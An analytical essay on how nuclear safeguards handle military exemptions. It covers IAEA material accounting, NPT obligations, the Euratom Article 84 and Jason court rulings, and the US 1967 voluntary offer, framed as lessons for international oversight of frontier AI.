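# Military exemptions in nuclear safeguards and what they suggest for international oversight of frontier AI

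## How nuclear inspections work and which states must accept them

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance that outsiders use to check that a country's nuclear material stays in its declared or permitted use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, applies them almost everywhere. Most governments have to let its inspectors in because they joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty. All five admit inspectors to some civilian plants but keep them out of military ones. International oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would need the consent of some of the same governments, and they would probably want to exempt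 their military work too.

### Counting uranium and plutonium

Safeguards exist because reactors and bombs use the same two elements, uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, while bomb designers want about 90 percent, but a plant that can make reactor fuel can be set up to make bomb material. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel as the reactor runs. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can then go into fresh fuel or a warhead. The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), describe the peaceful technology as "closely coupled" with the technology for making weapons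 material.

So the sight of an enrichment plant settles very little about what its owner intends. Inspectors count the material instead.

The counting starts with the state. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document that serves as the model for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, each government divides its nuclear plants into "material balance areas". Operators measure whatever enters and leaves each area, take a physical inventory from time to time, and report the figures through their government to Vienna. The sum at the end of each period is simple:

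material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock as measured

Suppose a plant opens the year with 200 kg of plutonium, takes in 800 kg and ships 750 kg. The books then show 250 kg. If the physical inventory finds 247 kg, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. That might mean theft, but it might also mean residue in the pipes or scales that read slightly low. Small measurement errors matter at a large plant, where a one percent error on the 800 kg of intake comes to 8 kg. INFCIRC/153 therefore requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy alongside the missing amount.

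Inspectors check the state's figures by auditing its records and taking their own measurements. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* describes the usual methods: instruments that measure an item's nuclear content without altering it, laboratory analysis of samples, and surface swipes that can reveal traces of undeclared processing. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the department calls "continuity of knowledge". A seal doesn't prevent anyone from opening a container, but it makes an opening hard to hide, so an inspector who finds it intact has good reason to think the previous measurement still holds. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than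 24,000 seals.

The IAEA measures missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. That amount includes an allowance for losses in processing and manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 contained in uranium below that level. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, or within three months if the material has been through a reactor. The goal is a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work before it could go into a weapon.

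The inspection schedule depends on these numbers, because inspectors aim to visit often enough that a significant quantity cannot disappear between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium for its own purposes, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore considers the agency chronically short of money, so any change to the number becomes a political fight among member states. If someone can build a weapon from less than 8 kg, the system arguably has a gap that better cameras would not close.

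Iran shows both how these measures are used and what happens when access stops. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, gives the agency's estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before its conflict with the United States and Israel. That is at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters in June 2026 that inspectors would first check whether their seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing. In September, Grossi said inspectors had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one June visit to the Bushehr power plant, as Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu* reported. The agency's timeliness goal for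 highly enriched uranium is one month. The European Union told the IAEA's board in *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026) that for 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities.

### Who must let inspectors in

Article III of the NPT both creates the duty to accept safeguards and limits it. The article begins: "Each non-nuclear-weapon State Party to the Treaty undertakes to accept safeguards" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Those safeguards must cover all nuclear material in all of the state's peaceful nuclear activities, at home or anywhere else under its control. They are meant to verify that the state does not divert the material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.

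Article IX divides the treaty's members into two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, the last of the five, first tested in 1964. India first tested in 1974, too late to qualify, and never joined the treaty.

No clause of the treaty requires the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspectors on their own territory, though they do have other obligations. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them, and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article III also forbids every member from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards will apply there.

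The word "peaceful" leaves a second gap, which concerns treaty members without nuclear weapons. The treaty forbids them nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy, so they may still fuel a submarine reactor. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets out how a state takes material out of safeguards for such a use. The state tells the IAEA about the activity, confirms that it breaks no promise to use that material only peacefully, and commits not to make nuclear explosives from the material while it is outside safeguards. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume once the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement may not involve "any approval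 or classified knowledge of the military activity". Governments planning nuclear-powered naval vessels were still consulting the agency about such arrangements in 2025, according to the EEAS statement.

Military exemptions are therefore available to non-nuclear-weapon states as well as the five nuclear-weapon states. But a non-nuclear-weapon state that uses one has promised not to build a bomb and must keep reporting how much material it has removed from safeguards.

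### Three kinds of agreement

Inspectors need a separate agreement with each state, or group of states, before they can start work, even with Article III in force. IAEA (2021), a guide to the legal framework, divides these agreements into three kinds.

| Agreement | Who has one | What it covers | What the IAEA can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT or in regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, which must conclude one | All nuclear material in all peaceful activities | Declared material stayed in peaceful activities; for some states, all nuclear material did |
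| Item-specific | India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT | The material, plants and equipment that the agreement names | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer | The five nuclear-weapon states, which have no duty to conclude one | Material in plants that the state offers and the IAEA selects | Material in the selected plants stayed in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

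Item-specific agreements are the oldest kind. Many began with a sale in which one country supplied a reactor or fuel and both governments asked the IAEA to check that the buyer used it as promised. These agreements are stricter than comprehensive ones in one respect, because the buyer must not use the listed items to further "any military purpose", which rules out nuclear submarines as well as nuclear weapons. But they cover only the listed items, so a second reactor that the country built on its own can make plutonium for weapons without breaching the agreement on the first.

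A voluntary offer also works from a list, but the state writes the list and can change it. The IAEA chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect. For 2024, it concluded that the material at the selected facilities in the five states had either stayed in peaceful use or been "withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". No other kind of agreement produces a conclusion with that second alternative. The conclusion would be true whether a tonne of plutonium was still under seal in a civilian store or the government had lawfully removed it for undisclosed purposes. It does not cover facilities that the state never offered or that the IAEA never selected.

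The best result available to a state with a comprehensive agreement is much stronger, but it requires a further document. Until the early 1990s inspectors concentrated on checking the material that governments had declared, which did not establish whether the declarations were complete. After the 1991 Gulf War they uncovered an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement in force. The next year their measurements in North Korea did not match that country's first declaration, and they concluded that it was hiding plutonium.

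The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must also report fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, the use of each building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Liou explains in *Legally bound* that inspectors may also enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples at particular locations. The agency can use this extra information to look for signs of undeclared plants. If it completes its evaluation and finds none, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to the EEAS statement, the agency drew this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 more.

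A non-nuclear-weapon state that signs an additional protocol must accept the whole model text. The five nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures to accept, according to the IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements*. All five have signed one. In Japan or Canada, the protocol helps inspectors check whether all nuclear material is in peaceful use, but that check makes little sense in a country with a nuclear arsenal.

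### A second inspectorate in Europe

In most of Europe the IAEA shares inspection work with the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which was created by a treaty that six western European countries signed in 1957. The European Commission employs Euratom's inspectors, and member states must accept them as a condition of membership. France, a founding member, therefore could not withhold its civilian plants from Euratom, although Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty exempts certain material intended for defence from inspection.

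The NPT allowed for this arrangement by letting states conclude their IAEA agreements jointly. The agreement that followed, dated 1973 and in force from 1977, was between the IAEA, Euratom and seven countries: Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands (IAEA 2022). France and Britain belonged to Euratom by then, but as nuclear-weapon states they did not join this agreement and each made a separate one. A French civilian plant can therefore receive both Euratom inspectors, whom France must admit, and IAEA inspectors, whom it has invited.

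The IAEA's founding statute lets the agency apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks, but the five nuclear-weapon states were neither required nor encouraged by the NPT to ask. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that the agency can use the plants they offer to try out new equipment and methods. Liou adds that verifying and sealing a shipment where it leaves a nuclear-weapon state is more efficient than starting verification where it arrives. These benefits explain why the IAEA would accept an offer, but not why President Lyndon Johnson made one in 1967, before the treaty was open for signature, or why the other four governments eventually did the same. All five set terms to keep the rest of their nuclear work closed to inspectors.

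## Euratom: how defence material was left out of European inspections

France arranged to keep European inspectors away from its nuclear weapons before it tested the first one in 1960. The Euratom Treaty, which it signed in March 1957 with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, contains a sentence that exempts certain defence material from inspection. That exemption is quite narrow, but the European Commission's rules for French plants exempt much more, and in 2005 the European Court of Justice ruled that the treaty does not apply to military activities at all.

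### The bargain of 1955 to 1957

Jean Monnet, who had recently stepped down as head of the European Coal and Steel Community, hoped that a shared nuclear industry would drive a European revival. But Deschamps's *Euratom and France's military plans* describes how the heads of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which ran France's nuclear research, worried that they would have to share French advances with their neighbours. The CEA's administrator, Pierre Guillaumat, was among those who wanted the weapons programme to come first. Some of the military high command objected to any European atomic body with authority over governments, because military and civilian nuclear work are hard to tell apart.

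The CEA came to support Euratom because France needed uranium and money. France needed increasing amounts of enriched uranium, but the United States was reluctant to trade uranium-235 for French plutonium, and the little it agreed to supply was expensive and too weakly enriched for military use. A European pool might help to pay for power stations and an enrichment plant. Sharing the cost of civilian nuclear power among six countries might also let France spend more of its own money on weapons. The French government therefore had good reasons to want Euratom, provided that Euratom did not supervise any of the weapons work.

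In June 1955 the foreign ministers of the six countries met at Messina in Sicily and set up a committee to plan closer economic and atomic cooperation, chaired by Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister. In *Combats inachevés*, Spaak (1969) recalls that at a conference in Noordwijk that autumn, his French counterpart Antoine Pinay warned him privately that the French parliament would never pass a treaty that got in the way of France's military development. Félix Gaillard, another French politician, told him the same. Spaak had reason to believe them, because the French National Assembly had rejected a treaty for a joint European army the year before. He writes that he looked for a compromise against his own convictions.

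West Germany, which could not develop nuclear weapons under the Paris Accords of October 1954, opposed the French demands. Deschamps reports that Bonn thought they broke the principle of equal treatment among members. Because military work needs secrecy, the Germans suspected that France could plead secrecy whenever it wanted to avoid inspection or sharing data, while its partners had to accept both. Those partners would also be indirectly helping French military research. According to Spaak, other negotiators wanted to ban military uses outright as a contribution to general disarmament. A ban would have met the German complaint because it would have bound everyone equally, but Pinay's warning ruled it out.

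Spaak tried a moratorium. Deschamps dates the proposal to May 1955, which cannot be right, because the Messina conference had not yet met and Spaak had no committee to chair. Spaak himself gives the date as 24 April 1956, before the ministers gathered in Venice, and he prints the text of the letter that he sent to each of them. Its terms were these:

- For a fixed period the members would give up making strategic nuclear weapons. If circumstances changed, only a unanimous vote of the Community's ministers could release them.
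- The promise would not cover atomic weapons that other countries supplied.
- After the period ended, a member could make nuclear weapons only if at least two other members agreed.
- Euratom would supply the fuel for any weapons that had this agreement, and would apply the same controls to that fuel as to any other.
- If fuel ran short, the ministers could vote unanimously to give a weapons programme extra. Otherwise Euratom would share out fuel according to civilian needs, and a state with a weapons programme would have to feed it from its own share.

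The ministers did not accept this proposal, under which Euratom's inspectors would have followed uranium into French weapons plants. France gave the moratorium an extremely restrictive interpretation, according to Deschamps, and a press campaign against the whole project was already under way in Paris. In the newspaper *Combat*, Michel Debré, later Charles de Gaulle's prime minister, accused Spaak of digging France's grave a shovelful at a time.

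In the autumn of 1956, Britain and France sent troops to seize the Suez Canal from Egypt and had to withdraw under American pressure. Deschamps writes that the humiliation convinced France that it needed nuclear weapons as soon as possible. French leaders held that they could promise purely civilian use only if the whole world gave up nuclear arms.

In January 1957 the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, gave way and accepted that supervision of fissile material would not apply to facilities involved in a member's national defence. (Spaak dates the breakthrough slightly earlier, to the end of 1956, when the heads of government stepped in.) Nobody had answered the German objection about discrimination, but equal inspections mattered less to Adenauer than the common market, which the same six governments were negotiating alongside Euratom.

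Accounts differ on what the six agreed. Deschamps concludes that France got its way and that the treaty concerns only civilian nuclear power. Spaak remembered a more even bargain, in which members kept some freedom to use nuclear energy for military purposes and accepted some controls on that use. By 1969 he thought France was breaking the treaty by using the freedom while refusing the controls, and that its partners had let it. Spaak was an aggrieved party writing a dozen years later, but the treaty's wording is closer to his description than to Deschamps's.

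### The wording of Articles 77 and 84

Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) contain the safeguards rules, which give the Commission powers that the IAEA lacks. Commission inspectors may at any time visit the places, see the data and question the people they need to for their work. A government can send officials with them, but the officials may not delay them. If someone refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. Where delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. Penalties for companies that break the rules range from a warning to the loss of their nuclear material, and include up to four months under an administrator whom the Commission and the national government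 choose together.

Under Article 77, the Commission must use these powers to satisfy itself that nuclear materials are "not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". A Euratom inspector therefore checks whether the holder is using material as it declared, while an IAEA inspector in Germany or Japan checks whether the material is still in peaceful activities. A French firm that declares plutonium as fuel for a power station and then sends it to a weapons laboratory has diverted it, but a firm that declares plutonium for weapons and uses it to make them has not. Germany's agreement with the IAEA enforces its NPT promise not to make nuclear explosives, which Article 77's test of declared use would not do by itself.

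Article 77 can also narrow the holder's choice. It requires the Commission to check that holders follow the treaty's supply rules and any safeguards obligations Euratom has accepted towards outside countries or international organisations. Euratom has agreements with several supplier countries on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and uranium supplied under one of them remains subject to its conditions, whatever use a French buyer might prefer to declare.

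Article 84 opens by forbidding discrimination "on grounds of the use" for which material is intended, so uranium meant for a warhead should get the same inspection as uranium meant for a power station. It then confines inspectors to the aims of the safeguards chapter. The exemption comes in its final paragraph. Set out as a test, material is exempt if its owner intends it for defence and one of these is also true:

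- it is "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose";
- it has been through that processing and now sits in a military establishment "in accordance with an operational plan".

A government therefore cannot take uranium out of inspection just by announcing that it is for weapons; the special processing must also have started. Article 84 exempts material and does not mention plants, although Adenauer's concession, as Deschamps describes it, concerned facilities. The chapter does not define "special" processing or an operational plan.

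Any member may rely on the clause, and it does not mention France, which at least removed explicit discrimination from the text. In practice, France was the country preparing nuclear tests, and the Paris Accords barred West Germany from doing the same.

### One batch of uranium

Suppose a French company holds ten tonnes of natural uranium, and the government wants it for warheads. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, so the batch contains 70 kg of that isotope. The company declares that the uranium is intended for defence.

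Article 77 covers uranium meant for weapons from the ore stage. The company handling it has to keep records and produce them for the Commission, as it would for any other uranium. A conversion plant then turns the uranium into a gas that an enrichment plant can use. This process is the same for power stations and weapons, so inspections continue.

Enrichment is harder to classify as ordinary or special processing. If the plant's waste stream contains 0.25 percent uranium-235, ten tonnes of natural uranium yield about 50 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The batch goes through the same treatment as reactor fuel until it passes the enrichment level that power stations use. Above that level a military purpose becomes increasingly likely, though some research reactors also run on highly enriched uranium. A lawyer could argue that special processing begins when the batch enters equipment set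 up to make weapons-grade uranium. Another could reply that all enrichment is ordinary processing, and that special processing begins only when a workshop turns the product into metal for a weapon. On the second view, inspectors could measure the entire 50 kg, which contains 45 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two significant quantities.

Even with the earlier cut-off, inspectors would learn a good deal, because the natural uranium and the tails would both stay on their books (unless the government claimed the tails for defence as well):

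product = 10,000 kg natural uranium − 9,950 kg tails = 50 kg

uranium-235 in the product = 70 kg − 24.9 kg = about 45 kg

Anyone with these figures can work out that the missing product was about 90 percent uranium-235. The estimate for a single batch would be poor, since an error of 0.1 percent in weighing ten tonnes comes to 10 kg. Over many batches the random errors would partly cancel, so the total would begin to reveal the size of the stockpile. A government that wanted to hide its stockpile would have good reason to keep inspectors out of the whole plant, not just away from the finished product.

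Under either reading of Article 84, metal is exempt from inspection once a workshop starts shaping it for a warhead. A warhead in a military store is also exempt. The text leaves a gap between these two stages. A finished component still at the factory is no longer being processed and is not yet in a military establishment, so strictly speaking an inspector could ask to count it, though it is hard to imagine any government agreeing.

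The exemption can also end. If France dismantled a warhead and diluted its uranium for a power station, the material would no longer be for defence, and the ordinary rules should apply again. Inspectors could measure the uranium that arrived, but they would have no record from inside the weapons programme to compare it with. Article 84 does not require reports like those the IAEA requires on submarine fuel outside safeguards.

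### French plants under the 2025 regulation

The Commission implements these articles by regulation. A 2022 evaluation found that the 2005 rules had worked but were becoming less effective, mostly because technology had changed, according to the European Commission's *New Euratom safeguards regulation* (2025). Their replacement, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), has applied since 6 July 2025. It includes a short chapter on the "nuclear-weapon Member State", which it defines as France. Britain, the only other member with nuclear weapons, has left. The preamble explains that some French plants, or parts of them, and some French material may be used in defence production, so inspectors need special procedures for them.

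That chapter consists of one article, Article 39, which sorts French plants and material by how close they are to military use.

| Plant or material in France | How the regulation applies |
|---|---|
| Plants, parts of plants or material that France has assigned to defence | It does not apply |
| Plants, parts of plants or material that France may assign to defence | As far as the Commission and France agree |
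| Plants that switch between civilian material and material that may go to defence | The operator describes the plant to the Commission and accounts for the civilian material |
| Plants that handle civilian and defence material at the same time, where France may restrict access | The same, except that France can hold back parts of the description for national security |

Under Article 84, material leaves inspection once special processing has begun, but under the regulation it leaves as soon as France assigns it to defence. The ten-tonne batch could therefore leave inspection as natural uranium in drums, before any special processing had begun. While the uranium is still only "liable to be assigned" to defence, an arrangement between the Commission and France determines what inspectors see. The regulation also exempts whole plants.

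The last paragraph of Article 84 would hardly justify an exemption this broad, since a regulation cannot widen an exemption in the treaty it rests on. The Commission does not appear to rely on that paragraph. For French material that may go to defence, the regulation cites the middle paragraph, which confines inspectors to the chapter's aims. The argument may be that if the aim is to check declared uses, and France has declared that the material is for its armed forces, little remains to check. But that argument would make the last paragraph of Article 84 unnecessary, and it is hard to reconcile with the article's opening ban on discrimination by use.

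The exemption can make civilian uranium harder to account for at plants that also do defence work. A plant might process civilian uranium from January to September and defence uranium for the rest of the year. The Commission has a description of the plant and a full account of the civilian uranium, but some of that uranium will still be in the pipes at the end of September and may come out with October's product. If the civilian account closes 3 kg short, the missing uranium may have ended up in the defence run. The records of that run might show whether it did, but France has to disclose only what it has agreed to disclose.

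Article 39 also makes some smaller concessions. In individual cases, the Commission and France may agree that inspectors see specific records instead of the usual shipping documents, since those could reveal where defence material came from or went. Some duties that other members have in connection with the IAEA's additional protocol do not apply in France. In return, any agreement between the Commission and France must allow the Commission's inspectors to safeguard civilian material and check compliance with Article 77. This lets the Commission vouch for French civilian material but gives it no general right to know how much material France has assigned to weapons.

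### The Jason reactor

The Euratom Treaty also has a chapter on health and safety, which contains no exemption like the one in Article 84 for safeguards. Whether that chapter applied to naval reactors and weapons factories remained unsettled for decades. The Community's lawyers were already examining the general scope of the treaty in February 1959, when Vogelaar's *Defining the Scope of the Euratom Treaty* (1959) set out the treaty's peaceful and military limits for the commissioners.

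In March 2001, an English court considered whether the Environment Agency had to apply a test from Euratom law to military nuclear sites. Under that test, a practice that exposes people to radiation needs a benefit to justify it. The court dismissed the case, which an applicant named Marchiori had brought against the agency. As Estates Gazette reported, the court found it striking that the Euratom treaty's recitals and list of tasks never refer to nuclear weapons, although a few powers already had them in 1957. It also relied on a 1978 opinion of the European Court of Justice, which it took to show that Euratom's real concern was a common market in nuclear goods.

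The recitals' omission of defence is weaker evidence than it seems, because Article 84 and the rules on secret inventions do mention it. The secret-invention rules let a government refuse to share certain information, but only for defence reasons. The Commission rejected the English ruling that September. With an appeal about to be heard, the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told Parliament that the British government had noted the Commission's views but still held that the treaty did not apply to military activities (Hansard, 2001).

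The Commission took the argument to the European Court of Justice in a case about Jason, a very small (10-kilowatt) reactor at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich. The Ministry of Defence ran it from 1962 to 1996 to train staff and support research for the navy's nuclear submarines. When Britain came to dismantle it, the Commission asked for information under Article 37 of the Euratom Treaty, and Britain refused. Article 37 obliges members to send the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that it can judge whether the plan could contaminate the water, soil or air of another member state.

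According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation is an indivisible aim, so the duty had to cover every source of danger, including a military reactor at the end of its life. Britain replied that the treaty covered only civil uses of nuclear energy.

Other disputes depended on the answer. In October 2003 the Commission had also taken Britain to court over waste from refitting and refuelling nuclear submarines at Devonport, according to Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* (2003). It threatened a further case over waste from the atomic weapons factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield.

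Before the judges decide a case, an advocate general gives them independent advice, which they usually follow. Leendert Geelhoed advised them to find against Britain. Nuclear Engineering International reported his view that Euratom's rules on such information covered a non-essential military reactor like Jason. He said governments had to hand over the data unless doing so compromised essential national security interests. He concluded that Britain had breached its obligations by restricting information and refusing to negotiate with the Commission.

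On 12 April 2005 the Court rejected that advice. It dismissed the Commission's case and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to fulfil its health and safety* (2005). The judges began with the Euratom Treaty's preamble. In their view, its references to peace, prosperity and the peaceful development of atomic energy showed that the treaty was non-military. They also compared it with the treaty for the European Economic Community, which the same six states had signed on the same day in 1957. That treaty contained provisions to protect national defence interests, but the Euratom Treaty had none. The Court inferred that military activities must lie entirely outside the Euratom Treaty, and held that it "is not applicable to uses of nuclear energy for military purposes", as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International.

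### Article 84 and the Court's reasoning

The lack of a general defence exemption in the Euratom treaty has been taken as proof that the treaty excludes defence completely. This inference depends on a view of what governments would accept. The Economic Community treaty lets a member take the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in arms production and trade. *Legal Basis for Regulating Military Strategic Procurement* (Meershoek, 2022) traces that clause to the founders' concern for military sovereignty after the plan for a European Defence Community failed. On this argument, states so careful about ordinary arms would not have opened their nuclear defences to the Commission without any protection. They must therefore have left a general exemption out of Euratom because they thought they did not need one.

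The Euratom Treaty has no general derogation for defence, but the last paragraph of Article 84 exempts some defence material, and nothing else, from inspection. If military activities lay outside the whole treaty, that paragraph would be unnecessary, because inspectors would have no authority over weapons material anyway. Lawyers usually avoid a reading that makes a clause pointless. The more natural inference, which favours the Commission, is that the drafters exempted some defence material from inspection because the treaty otherwise covered it, and put no such exemption in the health chapter because they meant that chapter to cover everything.

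A decent argument supports the Court's view. Safeguards follow uranium from the ore onwards, when it could still end up in either a power station or a bomb, so the safeguards chapter needs a rule about where civilian use ends. Article 84 could be that rule, which would make it a limit on the treaty's scope rather than an exception. The health chapter would need no such rule for a reactor like Jason, which the navy had used from the beginning and which never moved from civilian to military use.

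Under Article 84, uranium intended for defence stays within the treaty until special processing begins. This fits the Court's wording only if mining, conversion and perhaps ordinary enrichment count as civilian activities even when the customer is the army. That is reasonable for a plant that serves both markets, but the two readings conflict for a plant built only to make weapons material. The Court's wording exempts everything on the site, while Article 84 would still let inspectors count the raw uranium stored there.

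The history is also inconclusive. The French fought for two years to keep inspectors away from their weapons and won a narrowly worded clause, which would have been an odd thing to seek if the treaty excluded military matters anyway. Spaak, who chaired the talks, believed that the treaty imposed some controls on military use. Pinay's warning supports the opposite reading, since it is very hard to picture the French parliament voting for a treaty that let the Commission question the navy about its reactors.

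Geelhoed took a position between these positions. He would have applied the treaty to military reactors but excused governments from handing over information that affected essential security. That would have protected submarine secrets while still producing a waste plan for a disused 10-kilowatt training reactor. However, the treaty contains no such general exemption, so the judges would have had to invent one and then settle every dispute over which secrets were essential. The Court's ruling is not very convincing as a reading of the text, but it is probably right about what six governments would have signed in 1957. Some later European laws are more explicit, such as the EU's AI Act, which excludes military systems by name.

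The ruling makes the Commission's broad regulation on inspections easier to defend. If military uses are outside the treaty, material arguably leaves the treaty's scope as soon as France assigns it to its armed forces, even if no one has begun to process it.

### HMS Tireless and public safety

The next case concerned HMS Tireless, a British nuclear submarine that was in Gibraltar for repairs from May 2000 to May 2001 after what the authorities described as a minor accident. The Commission received complaints and asked Britain for information, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005). It then sued in case C-65/04, alleging that Britain had failed to inform the public as a 1989 Euratom directive required. The directive obliges governments to tell people which health measures will apply, and what they should do,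 in a radiological emergency.

Geelhoed was again the advocate general. The Court had not followed his earlier advice, and this time he advised the judges to dismiss the case, in an opinion of 1 December 2005 that Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to tell public about radiological emergency* (2005) summarised. A directive made under the Euratom Treaty cannot apply more widely than the treaty itself, and the Jason ruling had put naval reactors outside the treaty. He said he regretted that people could not be told about the potential dangers of the submarine. The Court dismissed the case in March 2006.

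Euratom's rules on waste plans and emergency information therefore do not apply inside naval dockyards. People who live nearby have to rely on their own government's rules, as do people across a border, whom Article 37 was meant to protect. Contamination from a naval reactor travels just as far as contamination from a civilian one. A second abstract in InforMEA describes the Jason judgment as opening a gap in how the EU oversees its members' radioactive waste. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the judges left open the possibility that the Commission could demand the Jason information under another treaty power, but only with the support of the Council of Ministers, where Britain and France both had seats.

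## The United States: the 1967 offer and the 1977 agreement

West Germany gave up its demand for equal nuclear inspections in January 1957, when Adenauer let France keep its defence plants away from Euratom's inspectors. Ten years later, complaints about unequal inspections held up the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union were drafting it to send IAEA inspectors into civilian plants in West Germany, Italy and Japan but not into their own. President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian plants as well, and in 1977 the United States and the IAEA signed an agreement to carry out his offer. Under it, the United States decides which plants are open to inspection and can withdraw its uranium from inspection by giving notice.

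### The deadlock of 1967

Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators in Geneva, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that by 1966 the biggest unsettled question was how to verify the treaty. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which it counted as a nuclear-weapon state, but refused to admit them to its own peaceful plants. West Germany and Italy did not want inspectors who might be Soviet citizens and, according to Bunn, also had doubts about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. The first American draft, in August 1965, had asked every party to help apply safeguards to peaceful nuclear activities. This treated all countries alike but committed them to very little, and the next draft left inspections out.

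Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community also objected on commercial grounds. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history printed with the treaty text, they expected inspections to make their plants less efficient. They also feared for their trade secrets, because IAEA staff would see their equipment and records. Their American competitors would face neither problem. Houck's *El ofrecimiento norteamericano de sometimiento voluntario a las salvaguardias* (1985) explains that the IAEA could not easily reassure them because it had little experience inspecting commercial plants.

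American officials knew how much competition in civilian nuclear energy mattered to their allies. In *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fisher told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that, apart from safeguards and the future of European unity, more of the allies' problems with the treaty concerned "national competition in the field of peaceful nuclear energy" than NATO's security arrangements.

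The delegates in Geneva had instructions not to give way on safeguards, so some of them worked out a text without permission. Bunn and a Soviet delegate, Roland Timerbaev, had got to know each other on walks in the nearby mountains. Timerbaev suggested that states could make their IAEA agreements "either individually or together with other states", which would let Euratom negotiate for its members and keep its own inspectors. The American and Soviet delegates each told their own government that the joint draft came from the other side.

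This was probably the text that a declassified State Department history calls the "Soviet compromise" of 1 September 1967, since that text contains Timerbaev's phrase. It still required inspections only in non-nuclear-weapon states. At a NATO meeting on 13 September, the West German ambassador, Wilhelm Grewe, called it discriminatory. He thought an earlier American draft was less objectionable, partly because an Anglo-American offer to accept safeguards made up for some of the discrimination. Italy's ambassador also complained of discrimination. Because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections, Canada was ready to reconsider its own objection, but only if the United States and Britain publicly promised to accept inspections of their peaceful activities.

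So the allies knew about the offer more than two months before Johnson announced it, and at least one of them was waiting for a public promise.

### Johnson's offer

Johnson made the promise on 2 December 1967, the 25th anniversary of the first sustained fission reaction. He said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. Under his offer, once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". He named the fuel in power companies' reactors and the plants that made and reprocessed it, the parts of the industry that German and Japanese companies worried about. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

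The IAEA had already tried out its procedures on four American reactors in 1962, but Johnson's offer covered a whole industry. The offer also included a condition that helped American companies, which would not have to admit inspectors until safeguards applied abroad. They ended up waiting longer than their competitors. Houck dates the European Community's agreement with the IAEA to February 1977 and Japan's to December 1977, while the American one came into force in December 1980.

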